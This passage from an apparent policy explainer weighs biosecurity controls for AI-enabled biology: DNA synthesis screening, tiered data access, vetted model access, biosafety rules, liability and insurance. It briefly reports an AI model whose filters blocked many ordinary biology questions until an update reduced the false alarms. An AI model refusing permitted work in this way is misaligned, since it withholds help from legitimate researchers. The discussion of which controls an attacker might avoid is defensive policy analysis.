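The EU has no general screening requirement yet, but its proposed Biotech Act includes gene synthesis screening (ARI, 2026). The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules may spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want access to the American market. For example, a German company that had to screen orders from American universities might well use the same software for its customers in Munich.

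### Restricting dangerous data

A small protein model can fall below every compute threshold, but its developer still needs data to train it. Some developers leave pathogen data out of training, as with Evo 2, but a competitor can add the data back if the dataset is public. Restricting access to the dataset would prevent this.

Steph Guerra proposes tiers of access, in which only legitimate scientists could use the datasets that would help an attacker most. She led RAND's 2026 study *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* and previously worked on biodefence policy in the White House, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, she says that drug and biotechnology companies already keep much of their data private. She is more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities.

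Restrictions would work best on new data. Scientists all over the world already have copies of genomes that have been public for years, and no rule can remove them all. But if a laboratory measured how thousands of mutations affect a dangerous virus, it could require people to apply for access to the data from the first day, so no uncontrolled copies would exist unless an approved user leaked one.

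Requiring approval to use a dataset would slow down honest research. If 200 laboratories each waited six weeks, the delays would add up to 1,200 weeks, or about 23 years, though the scientists could do other work in the meantime. Outsiders would also find it harder to check published results. These drawbacks are a good reason to restrict only a few datasets, but somebody has to choose them and may have to keep the list secret, as RAND and CLTR did with their list of red tools.

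American legislators have focused on theft. A bill from September 2026 would make the US cybersecurity agency responsible for protecting systems that hold genomic and biometric data, according to The National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*. Better security wouldn't stop a laboratory from publishing dangerous data.

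### Access for vetted users

A developer can also keep its model unpublished and let only approved people use it. The developer of a protein model, for example, might keep the weights on its own server and ask scientists to apply with proof of identity, confirmation from their employer and a description of their project. Approved scientists would send their requests to the server, which would log them. If someone who applied to design enzymes for washing powder started working on viral proteins, the developer could ask why or close the account.

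AI companies already give vetted users more access to language models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with filters so strict that they blocked many ordinary biology questions. The Hindustan Times reports that an update in August cut these false alarms by about 85 per cent, and that Anthropic began giving vetted life scientists more access in September. Vetting lets the company keep strict filters for other users while keeping the model useful to researchers such as virologists.

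Managed access doesn't work on the open version of ESM3 or any other published weights, because nobody can take them back. It is therefore mainly useful for future models, and universities would need somewhere to host theirs.

A public laboratory could do the hosting and some of the testing. Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in late 2026 to speed up medical research with AI and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Hindustan Times reports £100 million in government funding and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind hopes to give the lab trusted access to Gemini and to specialised science models. The EU's rules on models mostly leave out these specialised models.

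The laboratory is too new to have a track record. If the two companies provide everything they have promised, they will supply two-thirds of its resources, and it may have to judge their models. Its tests would be more convincing if it could publish unwelcome results without the companies' permission.

### Accidents, liability and insurance

People can also release a dangerous organism by mistake. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman, argues that work on AI and biology has focused on deliberate misuse and paid too little attention to accidents. AI lets more people, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories with little safety training, attempt ambitious experiments. If the number of experiments grows tenfold and each is as risky as before, accidents will grow tenfold too.

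Sudarshan and Hersman would make biosafety certification a condition of access to the riskiest models and tools. This would usefully extend vetting, because a scientist with a real employer and a good purpose may still work in an unsafe laboratory. They also propose a register of accidents and near misses, and containment standards for "self-driving" laboratories, where software runs the experiments. These laboratories would have to stop and wait for human review under certain conditions, such as when a microbe unexpectedly became resistant to drugs.

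They also want insurers, investors and grant-makers to consider biosafety standards before providing money. That could affect private laboratories, which American policy on dangerous research largely leaves alone. A White House policy from July 2026 restricts federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous and calls for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). But the White House accepts that stopping such experiments nationwide would take new legislation (Jones Day, 2026).

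Liability gives a private laboratory a financial reason to be careful. Suppose a precaution costs $100,000 a year and halves a 1 per cent yearly chance of an accident that would do $50 million of damage. The precaution prevents $250,000 of expected damage a year, so a laboratory that had to pay for the damage would take it, and an insurer might insist on it.

This works less well for a catastrophe. If the accident could start an epidemic that cost $50 billion, the same precaution would prevent $250 million of expected damage a year. But a laboratory with $10 million in assets can't lose more than $10 million, so the precaution would save it only $50,000 a year, and it would have no financial reason to spend the $100,000. Compulsory insurance could strengthen the incentive, but only up to the largest sum an insurer would cover.

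It is also unclear who should pay for any harm. In NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology*, Daniel Irowa-Omoregie and Jake Jordan describe work in which one company supplies the AI model, another makes the biological material and a third runs the experiment. Each has information that the others lack. An infection can also cross borders, so courts in several countries may have to decide who was responsible, and some victims may be unable to show what caused their losses. Irowa-Omoregie and Jordan mostly leave these questions open. A year earlier, in *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI* (2025), Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero of Johns Hopkins had asked the White House to clarify liability, partly because unclear rules can hold back useful work.

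### How the layers compare

RAND recommends nine measures, which Axios groups by four aims. The controls on data, access, DNA and laboratories fit those aims roughly as follows:

| Aim | Example | Does it work against someone with an open model on a private computer? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access to dangerous information | Tiered data, vetted users | Only for data and models that nobody has published |
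| Limit access to materials | DNA screening | Yes, if the person has to buy DNA or a new synthesizer |
| Detect misuse | Reports of suspicious orders, logs of model use | Orders yes, model use no |
| Deter attacks | Traceable records, good preparation for outbreaks | Yes, unless the person doesn't care about being caught or failing |

RAND considers preparation a deterrent because an attack is less attractive if vaccines and hospitals are ready for it. Gronvall would also spend more on vaccines and hospitals because they help against natural epidemics too.

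The four layers aren't independent, so even if each stopped half of all attempts, more than one in 16 could get through. A government weapons programme with its own scientists, data and synthesizers could avoid most of the layers at once, whereas a lone attacker with little money might have to get past all four. The layers therefore protect best against the kind of attacker considered in AI companies' tests for novices, and less well against the states and trained specialists who, according to Peppin and colleagues, account for most of the risk from biological tools.

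*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) compares proposals by feasibility and likely impact and prioritizes seven strategies. Enforcing existing protections for materials and equipment works whatever the model, as does detecting outbreaks and tracing their source, but removing dangerous information from a model depends on its developer.

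Another of their strategies, checking audit logs before making DNA, depends partly on which model the customer used. A supplier could ask for a record of how the customer arrived at a design. Someone who used an open model at home might not have one, but the supplier could treat a missing record as a reason to look more closely. Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, an experimental watermark in protein sequences, might also help to trace a design, but only if the model's developer added it.

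### Harms without a step to guard

These controls need a physical or commercial step that somebody can guard. In biology, ordering DNA can be such a step, but Gronvall notes that scientists can alter organisms in many ways without ordering DNA made from scratch.

A DNA supplier can refuse an order before the dangerous material exists, but image generation mostly has no such step. Someone with an open generator on a laptop can make a fake nude without buying anything or asking anyone for access. App stores and platforms can limit how apps and pictures spread, but they can't stop that person from making the picture.
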